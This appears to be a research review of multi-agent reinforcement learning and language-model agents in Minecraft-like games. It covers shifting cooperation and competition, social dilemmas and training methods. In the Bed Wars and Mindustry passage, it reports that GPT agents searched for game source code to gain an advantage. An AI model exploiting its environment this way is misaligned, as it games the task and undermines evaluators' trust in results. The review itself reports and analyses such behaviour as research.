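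Craftax-MA with individual rewards is the version of this project in which agents' interests could shift between aligned and opposed. Agents might fight monsters together and then compete for whatever lies beyond them. As with MAC, the published averages cover whole episodes, so readers can't tell from them whether the same two agents helped each other at one point and hindered each other at another.

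#### Trading in Craftax-Coop

In Craftax-Coop, the game with a Miner, a Forager and a Warrior, agents have to exchange goods to get far. An agent broadcasts a request for a resource such as stone, and for the next ten steps any agent that has the resource can hand it over from any distance. Al Omari and colleagues call this trading, although the rules don't require the receiver to give anything back. The three agents share every reward, so the giver loses nothing by handing over the resource.

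Al Omari and colleagues compared MAPPO with independent PPO and with PQN, a fast form of Q-learning. Agents trained with MAPPO traded most, followed by those trained with independent PPO. The Warrior needs the Miner's stone to make a stone sword, so counting swords helps check whether the trades served a purpose. Warriors made the sword mainly under MAPPO, less often under independent PPO and never under PQN.

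Yet MAPPO finished with the lowest return of the three, although the differences were small and it had learned fastest at first. Ranking the methods by number of trades would therefore give a different order from ranking them by return. Most agents died of hunger or thirst. Gathering food improves an agent's return only many steps later, by keeping it from starving, and the agents had trouble connecting the two. Adding 0.1 to the reward for each unit of food or water gained, and subtracting 0.1 for each unit lost, noticeably raised MAPPO's returns.

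More training did not help much. In a run of 5 billion steps, MAPPO gained only another 2% of the maximum reward after the first billion, and by the end agents reached the third of the nine levels in fewer than 2% of episodes.

Craftax-Coop cannot produce an alignment shift because its agents fully share one reward. Even so, they often failed to feed each other, although the shared reward gave them an incentive to. If agents with individual rewards let each other starve in a mixed-motive experiment, selfishness would therefore not be the only possible explanation.

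### Does competition make agents more capable?

Ye and colleagues set out to challenge a claim from Neural MMO, the research world for large populations. *Neural MMO* (2019) reports that large populations created competitive pressure, which encouraged agents to explore and develop skilful behaviour. Agents covered more of the map when more of them shared the world. *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020) attributes this to agents having no reason to explore until others were competing with them.

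Agents there belonged to populations, each with its own policy. In a large world with plenty of resources, different populations settled in different regions. Because members of a population shared a policy, they could not outcompete each other and so tended to look for an area large enough to feed them all.

OpenAI's *Neural MMO* describes tournaments in which agents trained in worlds of different sizes played together in one world. Agents from the larger worlds consistently did better. Because all the agents played under the same conditions, this is better evidence of skill than map coverage, which could rise merely because agents were avoiding each other.

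MAC seems to contradict these findings, but the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. Competition in Neural MMO came from many agents needing the same limited resources, while in MAC it came from a reward for hitting one of three other agents. The experiments also used different measures. Agents spread out in both worlds when competition increased, which counted as exploration in Neural MMO but went together with fewer achievements in MAC.

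Craftax-MA is closer to Neural MMO, because its agents also compete by using up what others need. Al Omari and colleagues found that each agent got less as the group grew. Agents trained in a crowded world might well still beat agents trained in an empty one, since the crowded world had less for each to collect. The Craftax-MA results don't show whether they would, because Al Omari and colleagues tested each group in a world of its own size. They could find out by training agents in groups of one, two and four and then testing them all together, as in the tournament.

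The evidence from Neural MMO is limited because it comes from an early version of the environment, which lacked the later progression system and generated its maps differently. Larger worlds and more agents also make it hard to separate the effect of competition from the effect of meeting a greater variety of situations.

Later work with Neural MMO made more progress on the problem that MARLÖ left open. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Suárez, Choe and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with over 200 participants, whose agents faced tasks, maps and opponents they had not encountered in training. The best entry scored four times as high as the organisers' baseline.

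In the original Neural MMO, whether a nearby agent was a threat depended on the situation. Two populations could ignore each other when resources were plentiful, but not when they ran short. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) describes a contest that assigned agents to teams in advance, with sixteen teams of eight in each game. In the opening stages, entrants advanced based on how often their team finished first. Only one team can finish first, so any alliance between teams would have to end before the game did, much as in Diplomacy. In the first stage, each entrant faced fifteen scripted teams, some of which attacked any agent that came near, so an entrant had little chance of allying with them.

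## Language-model agents in multiplayer Minecraft

Agents that learn from reward start without knowing what a pickaxe is for. Scientific American reported that Dreamer, an agent trained this way in Minecraft, took about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, even with extra rewards for the steps towards it. An expert human takes 20 to 30 minutes. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, describes its successor, Dreamer 4, which was trained using only existing data and practised inside a learned simulation of Minecraft.

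Language-model agents usually get neither kind of training. The underlying model has already learned from a lot of text, including much about Minecraft, and its weights stay fixed during the game.

### How such an agent plays

A layer of control software, often called a harness, connects the model to the game. A typical round goes like this:

1. The software sends the model a prompt with its goal and instructions, a written account of its surroundings and any new chat messages. In *PillagerBench* the account covers nearby blocks and creatures, the contents of opened chests, and the agent's own health, hunger, position and possessions.
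2. The model writes a program, for example to walk to a tree and cut it down, using functions from a library such as Mineflayer.
3. The software runs the program and returns the result, or an error message, as text.
4. The model may message its co-players or add to its notes, and then writes the next program.

The policy therefore consists of the model, its prompt, its notes and the control software. Changing any of them can change how the agent plays.

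A language-model agent with a goal in words has no reward function, and so no return or discount factor, unless the researcher adds a score. This makes it harder to tell what kind of game the agents are playing. Testing for a social dilemma requires numbers for the payoffs R, P, S and T, which a goal such as "Build a thriving civilization" does not provide. It does not specify how much weight an agent should give its own hunger relative to everyone else's.

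It is also harder to tell where a language-model agent's behaviour comes from. Agents in Gathering learned to tag each other by collecting apples and firing the beam in the game. A language-model agent that rations food may be responding to scarcity, or it may be repeating what people in its training text do when food is short. Hidden rules, like those Guo and colleagues added to Cleanup, help separate the two because a rule that researchers have just invented won't be in the model's training text.

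In return, researchers get agents that can make tools and talk to each other from the first minute.

### Four agents and a dragon

Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four agents the single shared goal of defeating the Ender Dragon. The agents started in a random world on Easy difficulty, with the standard Mineflayer library, its pathfinding plugin, a one-paragraph objective and their general instructions. They could use the game's chat and a set of shared notes.

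The team killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, including nearly 14 hours of fighting in the End, the dragon's home. The agents died 605 times and wrote 2,783 programs, more than a fifth of which ended in an error. Each agent wrote a program about every 2.3 minutes (2,800 ticks) on average, whereas many reinforcement-learning agents choose a new action every few ticks.

The agents divided the work themselves, without assigned roles. They also shared what they had learned and recovered items that teammates had dropped when they died. Recovering items takes time, but all four agents had the same goal of killing the dragon, so helping also served the helper's own goal. The run is good evidence that such agents can organise task roles over a long period. It can't show whether they would help when doing so set back their own progress, and no alignment shift could occur because the goal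 stayed the same.

It is also unclear how much the team mattered. A team is evidently not essential, since Faldor and colleagues mention a community project in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon on Normal difficulty. The comparison isn't direct, because that agent had 37 ready-made Minecraft tools.

In *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check whether a task with a deadline needs more than one agent. They estimate how long the most capable agent would need to do all the work alone, and divide that by the time available. If the result is above 1, no agent can finish in time alone. Their tasks, such as building a shelter before lava arrives, average between 1.1 and 1.4. The dragon run had no deadline, so its value would be close to 0. Running the same set-up with one, two and four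 agents would show how much the extra agents contribute.

The dragon run was Faldor and colleagues' first launch, so they did not pick the best of many. But a set-up that works only one time in five could still succeed on its first attempt.

Some conditions also favoured the agents. Hunger can't kill a player on Easy difficulty, and Mineflayer gave the agents the dragon's internal state as well as the usual data on hidden blocks. Cheating doesn't seem to have been a factor. A fifth agent watched for it throughout, the researchers reviewed a sample of the logs, and neither found any.

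### Fifty agents and too little food

A larger group with a vaguer goal did much worse. In *Agents in Games* (2026), the startup investor Y Combinator describes experiments it ran with Olam Labs, a company that builds multi-agent environments. The first experiment, Civ50, put 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents in a survival world for three hours with the goal of building a thriving civilisation. They had a directory of all the agents, a shared computer for files and programs, and private messages.

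Within 90 seconds, the 50 agents had cut down almost every tree within reach of the starting point. Greed may have had little to do with it, although the result looks like the grove. All the agents ran on the same model, had the same goal and started near the same trees, and collecting wood is the usual first step in Minecraft, so each probably did what would have made sense for a lone player. The colony's plan soon included replanting saplings and exploring farther away to avoid duplicating the local harvest, which fits a failure of coordination better than a conflict of interest.

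Ada, the first agent in the directory, wrote that plan. Other agents began asking Ada for approval, and a hierarchy formed in the order of the list. Shuffling the directory separately for each agent would show whether the group still settles on one leader. An earlier experiment by the startup Altera, with up to 1,000 agents in Minecraft, also produced specialist roles, but the researchers had nudged the agents in the prompt, according to OODA Loop's *These AI Minecraft characters did weirdly human stuff all on their own*.

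Twenty-two of the 34 deaths in Civ50 came in the first 20 minutes, around the first night. An agent called Vera, for example, killed a skeleton, turned its bone into fertiliser and took it to the farm, but was killed there by a spider. Dead agents respawned and lost only what they were carrying, yet the group abandoned many of its more ambitious projects and spent later nights in shelters.

Y Combinator attributes this caution to the early deaths, which may be right, but there are at least two other possible causes. After the third night, Ada ordered everyone to stop optional building and distant scouting because the workforce was hungry, according to the memo. The control software also added a line to a death log on an agent's computer whenever it died, which could make a model treat death as more serious than it was. Rerunning Civ50 without the log, or with plenty of food, would help separate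 these explanations.

The dragon hunters reacted to death very differently, carrying on even though they died about 5.6 times per agent per hour, compared with 0.23 in Civ50. The two runs differed in model, software and group size, but the goals may explain part of the gap. Dying on the way to a dragon delays the hunt, whereas a thriving civilisation presumably requires its inhabitants to stay alive.

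Food in Civ50 went through an agent called Ines, which kept a queue of hungry agents and approved withdrawals. In one message, Ines allowed an agent called Lorcan a single cooked cod. Ada's instructions were to take food only from named, reserved chests and never to throw it to someone in a crowd, presumably because anyone nearby could pick it up. Ines also had to confirm that the right agent had eaten before marking it as served.

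This was the closest Civ50 came to mixed motives. The agents shared a goal, but a cod feeds only one agent, and Minecraft's ordinary rules let anyone empty a chest. The prompt is compatible with the agents caring only about the colony, in which case the ledger tracked who needed food most, or with each caring mainly about its own survival, in which case it protected against theft. A researcher could learn more by telling some agents that only their own survival matters and checking whether they still wait for Ines's approval.

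The agents sent about 5,900 messages, or one per agent every minute and a half. Four of them once spent 11 minutes, more than half a Minecraft day, choosing a single agent to spread fertiliser on a wheat field, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026).

However, the hierarchy may not have been a mistake. In tests by Yi and colleagues, centrally coordinated teams did better than teams whose members coordinated among themselves, because they spent less time exchanging messages and waiting for models to respond. Both did worse than a hand-written program that had full information about the game. Yi and colleagues can also pause the game while the models generate responses, which helps distinguish bad planning from slow responses.

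### Team against team

Y Combinator and Olam Labs also set ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents against ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents in Bed Wars, a Minecraft game in which each team tries to destroy the other's bed. A team's dead players can return as long as its bed survives. 凤凰网 reports that the GPT team was more aggressive and used more complex tactics, while the Claude team favoured defence.

A fault in the agents' tools, which at one point left them unable to break blocks, complicates this comparison. GPT agents worked out what was wrong and told their teammates how to get around it, while some Claude agents concluded that the blocks were unbreakable and gave up. An agent that believes this has little reason to attack a bed behind a wall, so some of the Claude team's caution may have come from the fault rather than from how its agents treat rivals.

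The same two models also competed in Mindustry, a strategy game about factories and defences, with 50 agents on each side. GPT won six of seven matches. If the sides were equally good, one of them would still win at least six of seven about 12.5% of the time. ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), a summary of a ZDNet article, reports that GPT agents in the contests between models looked for source code that would give them an advantage, and that Claude agents did not exploit the games this way. The score may therefore partly reflect differences in the agents' behaviour outside the game.

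The researchers compared the GPT team to a swarm that splits work into small tasks and constantly exchanges messages, and the Claude team to a group that has a single leader and makes decisions fairly democratically. But the agents in Civ50, which waited for Ada's approval, also ran on GPT-6.1 Sol. Since agents running the same model apparently organised themselves quite differently in another game, these descriptions probably don't capture fixed traits of the models.

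PillagerBench is a more controlled test of team competition. Two teams of two play two-minute matches, and each team's result is its own points minus the other team's, so the game is zero-sum. In the simpler of its two games, Mushroom War, mushrooms grow back only if a team keeps clearing slime from its own area. One agent can clear while the other harvests, and either can sabotage the other team by breaking its mushrooms or placing slime in its area. In the second game, Dash & Dine, teams grow and cook food, and only three kinds of dish earn points.

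TactiCrafter, a language-model team built for the benchmark, writes up to six lines of tactics before each match. Afterwards it updates its notes on how the game works and uses the other side's chat to guess their tactics. With GPT-4o as its model, it won 46% of matches against scripted teams, counting a draw as half a win. A simpler set-up with a single prompt won 42%, and random play won 15%. One of the scripted teams did nothing, and matches against it made up a fifth of the total. If TactiCrafter won all of those, it won only about a third of the rest. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better.

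Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, cut the win rate to 36%. Tactics seem to have mattered more than slow replies. o3-mini took 25 seconds to reply on average, and matches lasted two minutes. But agents wrote their first program before the match began and most didn't need a second, so they lost only about nine seconds per match to waiting, by the benchmark's formula. With o3-mini, the team denied its opponents more points than with GPT-4o but scored far fewer itself.

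TactiCrafter also became too specialised, although its network never changed. After five matches against one scripted team, it won 47% of its next matches against that team and 38% against others. After twenty matches against a copy of itself in Dash & Dine, it went from leading the scripted teams by an average of 3 points to trailing them by 5.2. Notes alone produced a familiar weakness of self-play, in which an agent adapts to its own habits. The exact numbers are uncertain because there were only three repetitions, but the results clearly show that a co-player with a fixed network can play differently from one match to the next.

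### Separate goals and a contract

Bed Wars and PillagerBench fix the teams before play starts, and the dragon hunt, Civ50 and the deadline tasks of Yi and colleagues give everyone the same goal. None of them is set up for players to change sides. The best Minecraft setting for studying changes of side is an earlier project that PillagerBench cites, in which agents with diverging goals negotiate a contract that benefits them all. The agents resemble Voyager, a Minecraft agent that writes programs and saves them in a growing skill library. TactiCrafter's tactics follow the format of these contracts, with short numbered lines that set out what each named player will do and under what conditions.

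In the grove example, a contract could get both players to spare the trees when player 2 has the better axe. If both fell the trees, player 1 gets 0.5 logs and player 2 gets 3.5. Each gets 3 if both spare them, so player 2 would not agree to this without compensation. But both do better than under mutual felling if they promise to spare the trees and player 1 promises to give player 2 between 0.5 and 2.5 logs. With a transfer of 1.5 logs, player 1 ends up with 1.5 and player 2 with 4.5.

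A contract of this kind can cause an alignment shift because it gives two players a new reason to help each other. It works only if player 1 pays once the trees are safe, and Minecraft doesn't enforce payment. Hughes and colleagues' learning agents formed alliances when the game enforced contracts or fined players for breaking them. Language-model agents may keep a promise even without a penalty for breaking it, perhaps because they were trained or prompted to be honest, in which case a different prompt could change the result.

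Minecraft could be used to test directly whether an agent keeps an agreement after gaining an advantage. Two agents, each with the written goal of collecting as many logs as possible for itself, would start with equally good axes and could agree to spare the trees. Halfway through, the researcher would give one of them a better axe. That agent could keep the agreement, break it or ask for a payment. Repeating the test with different prompts and different control software would help show how much its choice depends on the axe.

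## Why shifting roles make training unstable

A language-model agent enters the grove with habits it has already formed, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to form its habits while its co-players are forming theirs. Most of the resulting problems affect any group of learners, even a team with one shared reward. Alignment shifts make several of these problems worse, although much of the evidence comes from games in which the players' interests don't change.

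### Old experience goes stale

If an independent learner i takes action aᵢ in state s, the next state s′ follows with probability

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) × P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the co-players' actions, π₋ᵢ for the policies that produce them, and the sum runs over all the actions the co-players might take. The game's rule P stays the same, but the agent only experiences Pᵢ. Both Pᵢ and the agent's average reward change whenever π₋ᵢ does.

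In the night phase of the three-phase example, guarding the door is worth 3.6 crates of food on average if the partner's chance of guarding, q, is 0.9, but only 0.8 crates if q is 0.2.

An agent can follow slow changes of this kind if it learns only from recent events. But deep Q-learning trains on random samples from a replay memory of past steps. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) points out that these samples reflect policies the co-players no longer follow. Suppose half of an agent's memory dates from when q was 0.9 and half from after it fell to 0.2, and the agent tried both actions equally often in each period. On average it learns as if q were 0.55, which makes guarding seem worth 2.2 crates and hiding 2.1, so it keeps guarding. At the current q of 0.2, guarding is worth 0.8 crates and hiding 1.4.

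Non-stationarity can occur without mixed motives. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated it in small StarCraft battles where all agents on a side shared one reward. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes it between pure rivals in rock-paper-scissors, where a learner that favours paper teaches its opponent to favour scissors, which gives the first learner a reason to change again.

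Stale records may also have affected the results in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues compared memories of 100,000 and 1 million steps, which hold roughly the last 100 and 1,000 episodes. They found that agents with the larger memory defected less, and they attribute this to extra practice. But when agents' use of the beam changed during training, it almost always rose, so the larger memory also held more games against less aggressive co-players. The comparison can't separate the effect of those older games from the effect of extra practice.

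A partner can shift between cooperating and competing under one fixed policy, so the shift alone doesn't make the environment non-stationary. If the partner guards every night and grabs every diamond, an agent that can see the time of day can learn what to expect. The problem arises when the agent can't see what caused the shift. If the partner fells trees only when it has a good axe in its pack, the agent sees an average of the partner's behaviour with and without the axe. This average changes as the partner gets better at finding axes, even if its policy in the grove stays the same.

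### Which way each phase pushes

Let a player cooperate with probability p and its partner with probability q. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO estimate how the player's return would change if p rose slightly, and then move p in whichever direction increases the return. For the three phases, the gradients are:

| Phase | Player's expected payoff | Gradient in p |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 1 + 2q + p(2q − 1) | 2q − 1 |
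| Grove | 1 + 3q − p | −1 |
| Diamond | 2 + 2q − 2p | −2 |

In the grove, the gradient is −1 whatever the partner does. Two learners who each spare the trees 90% of the time get 2.8 logs each, but either could get slightly more by sparing them less often. Both follow that gradient until they fell every tree and get 1 log each. A player would gain far more if the partner spared the trees more often (a higher q), but an independent learner's gradient does not include this gain because only the partner controls q.

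At night, a player learns to guard more often if its partner guards more than half the time, and less often otherwise. If both players learn at the same speed, they end up guarding together when their initial probabilities of guarding add up to more than 1, and hiding when they add up to less. A player who starts at 0.9 can therefore lead a partner who starts at 0.3 to guard, but not one who starts at 0.05. The same algorithm with the same rewards may produce two players who guard reliably in one training run and two who hide in the cellar in the next.

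Cooperation is much harder to learn in other Stag Hunts. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses one in which two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 1 each. If only one player hunts the stag, that player loses 10 and the other gets 3. Hunting the stag is then the better choice only if the partner does so more than 11/12 of the time. If two learners both start below that level, each makes the other less likely to hunt the stag. By the paper's formula, policy gradient therefore reaches the stag outcome from random starting points at most 16% of the time. If the loss is 100 instead of 10, the limit is about 2%. When Tang and colleagues ran PPO on games with losses from 5 to 100, it rarely reached the stag outcome, and did so less often as the loss grew.

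In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) tested a grid of starting points in another Stag Hunt. Ordinary policy gradient led to cooperation from 27% of them. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where players can respond to earlier moves and so have some reason to cooperate, it did so in 8 of 100 runs.

Exploration adds noise where the choice between guarding and hiding is closest. At q = 0.55, guarding is better by 0.1 crate on average, but it yields either 4 crates or none, with a standard deviation of about 2. An agent would need about 400 nights of guarding to reduce the error in its average to 0.1. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda et al., 2026) argues that an ordinary learner can't distinguish a partner's random exploration from a real shift towards defection, and that cooperation never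 recovers once it falls below the threshold. "Never" is probably too strong, because the argument concerns the average gradient, and real learners sometimes have lucky streaks.

### One network for several phases

These problems don't require an alignment shift, since each phase would cause them even as a separate game. But an agent normally uses one network for the whole day. In the extreme case, the network can't distinguish night from the grove and has a single p for both. The gradient is then (2q − 1) − 1 = 2q − 2, which is negative for every q below 1, so the agent learns to hide even when its partner guards on 90% of nights. If three-quarters of its experience comes from nights, guarding becomes more likely only when q is above 2/3.

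A real network's input shows whether it is dark, so the network can learn to act differently at night. But it still uses many of the same weights in both phases, so an update that makes the agent fell more trees may also make it hide more often. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) defines this kind of gradient conflict as a negative cosine between two tasks' gradients, meaning that they point in partly opposite directions.

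The damage can persist after the conflict ends. Suppose learning to fell trees temporarily pulls both players' chance of guarding below one half. The night gradient then becomes negative too. By the time the networks can separate the phases, each player does better by hiding because the other is hiding. A game that was always a Stag Hunt would not have pushed them below that threshold in this way.

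It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In a network that controls a robot, *MorphAct* (2026) found negative cosines between gradients in about 48% of comparisons between tasks, but also in 39–43% of comparisons within a single task. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) found that when language models learn several tasks by reinforcement learning, the tasks' gradients are nearly at right angles and interfere little. Neither result comes from a multiplayer game. Tang and colleagues report that a single policy trained across many altered reward functions collapsed into one kind of behaviour. They also trained one network that could cooperate or compete depending on its partner, but its training partners had fixed policies. This suggests that one network can represent both behaviours, and that it is harder to learn them while the partner is also learning.

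The most relevant experiment is in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024), which trained the same agents on games with different incentive alignments. Two players with four coins each either keep their coins or put them in a pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor f and splits it equally. Contributing changes a player's own payoff by 2f − 4, which is −3 when f is 0.5, −1 when f is 1.5 and +3 when f is 3.5. The agents therefore have to learn opposite choices for different values of f.

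When the agents saw f only with random error, they cooperated less in the cooperative and mixed-motive games but still defected in the competitive ones. This is plausible because contributing costs a player 0.75 coins on average across the four values of f that Orzan and colleagues use as examples (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3.5), so an agent that knew nothing about f would do best to always keep its coins. The experiment varied what the agents could observe and did not compare shared with separate networks, so it is better evidence that agents cooperate less when they cannot reliably tell whether their interests align than that conflicting gradients reduce cooperation.

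### Who earned the reward?

Credit assignment means working out which actions, by which agent, led to a reward. If both players in the grove receive the total number of logs as their reward, a reward of 4 shows that one of them spared the trees, but not which one. Each player therefore has to average over many mornings to learn the effect of its own choice. Du and colleagues add that agents find it hard to tell a teammate's exploration from chance events. Some agents also become "lazy", contributing little while still receiving the team's reward.

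Individual rewards give a clearer signal because each player counts only its own logs, but they leave out the three logs that sparing gives the partner. Al Omari and colleagues think noisy credit assignment explains why returns in Craftax-MA fell more steeply under a shared reward as groups grew.

Both versions of the problem occur without alignment shifts, and fixing one can bring back the other. Du and colleagues give the example of a footballer who receives a bonus for each goal. The bonus shows who scored, but it may also lead a player to shoot instead of passing to a better-placed teammate.

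Shifts in alignment make credit assignment harder because one action can have effects both when players' interests align and when they conflict. A player who grabs the diamond is rewarded immediately, but the partner may not refuse to guard until a later night. By then many other things have happened, and the partner might have hidden even without the grab. A gift of food can help both players get through the night but also strengthen a rival for the diamond. Agents in Craftax-Coop already struggled to connect gathering food with avoiding starvation, a link that doesn't depend on a co-player's response. Connecting a grab with a later refusal is probably harder.

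### Agreeing to cooperate, but not on how

Players who all want to cooperate may still prefer different ways of doing so. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, study this with a repeated game called Bach or Stravinsky. If both players choose Bach, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

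One of the methods tested trains one policy to maximise a measure of the players' joint welfare and a second to punish a partner who deviates. Maximising total reward favours Bach (4 + 1) over Stravinsky (2 + 2), while a measure that penalises inequality favours Stravinsky.

| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise total reward, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both penalise inequality, trained together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
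| One of each, trained separately | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each agent in the mixed pair cooperated by its own standard, but the pair got the worst possible result. Each agent probably treated the other's version of cooperation as defection and punished it.

Agents trained with the same method can also disagree. Partners from the same training run of LOLA, which accounts for how an agent's update will affect its co-player's next update, earned average payoffs of 2.69 and 1.34. When Stastny and colleagues paired agents from different runs, the averages fell to 1.30 and 0.70. Some runs had settled on Bach, others on Stravinsky, and others on alternating between them.

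Teammates with identical rewards can also have incompatible habits, such as driving on different sides of the road, but they don't care which habit the team adopts. Conflict over which outcome to choose requires mixed motives, but it doesn't require players' alignment to shift. The payoffs in Stastny and colleagues' games never change. They note that Gathering and Wolfpack each have one obvious cooperative outcome, so good results in those games are weak evidence that agents can resolve such conflicts.

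An alignment shift could make the players renegotiate an agreement they had already reached. When their axes are equal, the obvious agreement is to spare the trees. Once player 2 has the better axe, player 1 has to give player 2 logs in return for sparing the trees, and many different amounts would suit both. An agent that has learned to give 1 log may then meet one that has learned to demand 2. No experiment by Stastny and colleagues changes the payoffs partway through, so the size of this effect is a guess.

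### Habits from playing with copies

The drop in LOLA's payoffs also shows a weakness of self-play. Partners that learn together come to rely on each other's habits. Two copies of an agent that always guard the door never meet a partner that hides, so training hardly shapes what they would do after a failed night. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) similarly argues that without a variety of opponents, agents have no incentive to learn to adapt within an episode.

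An agent can score well in self-play and still depend heavily on its partner. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports a Stag Hunt in which agents that settled on the stag earned a team return of about 60, and those that settled on hares earned about 20. When the researchers disturbed the partner's behaviour, the stag hunters lost a much larger share of their return than the hare hunters did. Stag hunting may still be better, because the stag hunters would have to lose two-thirds of their return before they fell to 20.

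Du and colleagues list unfamiliar partners as a challenge for both teams and mixed-motive games. When alignments shift, partners can also differ in when they change sides. In the three-phase example, a player accepts the coin toss only if another night is likely enough, and that threshold depends on the player's discount factor. Copies of an agent share a discount factor, so they always change sides together. But if another night is 75% likely and twenty steps away, an agent that doesn't discount later rewards will wait for the toss, while a stranger with a discount factor of 0.99 will grab the diamond.

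### Betrayal is easier to discover than reconciliation

Tang and colleagues saw cooperation collapse in a two-player version of Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two agents can trap fast-moving prey by surrounding it, but the larger agent can also eat the smaller. During training, the agents first learned to hunt and sometimes caught prey while close to each other. Then one accidentally attacked the other and received a large bonus, which made its policy more aggressive. Eventually they kept apart and hunted alone.

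Either player can end cooperation alone, but both must act to restore it. Suppose both players have learned to hide at night, and each still guards 5% of the time to explore. They guard together on only one night in 400. When one guards, the other is hiding 95% of the time, so the player who guards usually learns that guarding loses a crate.

Teams have this problem as well. In one version of the game in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017), the stag runs away from the hunters. The agents never learned to hunt it because they were unlikely to reach it at the same moment by chance. In another version, the stag chases the nearest agent. Even agents that valued their partner's reward could learn to avoid it, because they were usually alone when they met it early on. A bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations doesn't reliably help either. In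 a more aggressive version of Agar.io, where being partly eaten carried no penalty, agents with such a bonus made almost no joint catches.

When alignments shift, agents need a longer sequence of rare events to learn from. To learn that grabbing the diamond leads to a later loss, an agent must grab it, reach another night, have its partner refuse to cooperate and lose food as a result. To learn that forgiving can help, the partner must then guard again and find that the agent does too. Leibo and colleagues observe that agents often learn whether to cooperate while they are still learning how, and that a partner set on defecting can make it difficult to learn how. If one player starts grabbing diamonds before the pair can defend a door properly, they may never discover how much reward a successful night brings.

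Betrayals can also become too rare. Once two agents each accept the coin toss 99.9% of the time, a grab happens only about once in 500 days, so neither gets much practice at responding to one. The wait is longer in a slow game. At the 72 steps per second measured for MineDojo, simulating 400 Minecraft days takes about 37 hours, and in that time the two hiding players would, on average, both guard the door on one night.

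## Training methods for cooperating without being exploited

Researchers can stop two agents from felling every tree by rewarding them for sparing trees. But agents trained this way keep sparing trees even when a partner fells everything, and they get no logs while the partner gets four. It is harder to train an agent that cooperates with cooperators and loses little to partners that don't cooperate. Researchers have tried several approaches, which need very different amounts of information about the co-player.

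### A critic that sees every action

MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each agent i its own centralised critic, Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), to estimate its return. Training alternates between two updates:

1. The critic's estimate moves towards rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′₁, …, a′ₙ), the latest reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step.
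2. The policy moves in whichever direction raises Qᵢ, taking the co-players' actions as given.

Each agent in MADDPG has its own critic, so the method works with shared, opposed or mixed rewards. Each critic takes every player's action as input, which reduces the problem of co-players that are still learning. If player 2 starts guarding the door less often, the input still shows who guarded each night, so the critic's estimate for a night with two guards can stay much the same. MADDPG did better than independent learning in small two-dimensional worlds, some cooperative and some competitive.

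An accurate critic doesn't remove the dilemma, though. In the grove, it would assign felling a value one log higher than sparing, whatever player 2 did, and the policy would learn to fell. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, tested existing algorithms on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the grove. Independent PPO and MAPPO, which has a centralised critic, were the least cooperative across their matrix games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two independent PPO learners ended up with a combined payoff equivalent to 2 logs out of a possible 6.

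### Sharing the reward

The most direct remedy is to make each agent care about the others' rewards. Each agent trains on

r̂ᵢ = (1 − w)rᵢ + w r̄

where r̄ is the group's average reward and w is between 0 and 1. OpenAI Five's team spirit had the same form.

If player 1 spares with probability a and player 2 with probability b, the average in the grove is 1 + a + b logs. Player 1 then trains on

(1 − w)(1 + 3b − a) + w(1 + a + b)

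which changes by 2w − 1 for each unit of a. Sparing is therefore the better choice once w exceeds 1/2, whatever player 2 does. With w = 0.75, player 1's reward looks like this:

| | Player 2 spares | Player 2 fells |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 spares** | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Player 1 fells** | 2.5 | 1 |

The right-hand column also shows that a player that doesn't share can exploit one that does. If player 2 doesn't share (w = 0), it fells every tree and gets 4 logs. Player 1 gets none, but trains on a reward of 1.5, which is more than the 1 it would get by felling too. More training won't help, because player 1 is already choosing the action with the higher training reward.

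Larger groups need more sharing. Suppose a player still gives up 1 log by sparing and the rest of the group gains 3 in total. In a group of twelve, one player's restraint raises the average by only 2/12 of a log, so w has to exceed 6/7.

Sharing all rewards doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Morri and colleagues tested QMIX, which trains agents on their total reward, and it missed the best outcome in all three of their symmetric matrix games. In a two-player version of Cleanup, it achieved a high total reward, but one player received much more than the other.

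Wei and colleagues add a preference for equality. Their agents maximise

u = (α r_self^ρ + (1 − α) r_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

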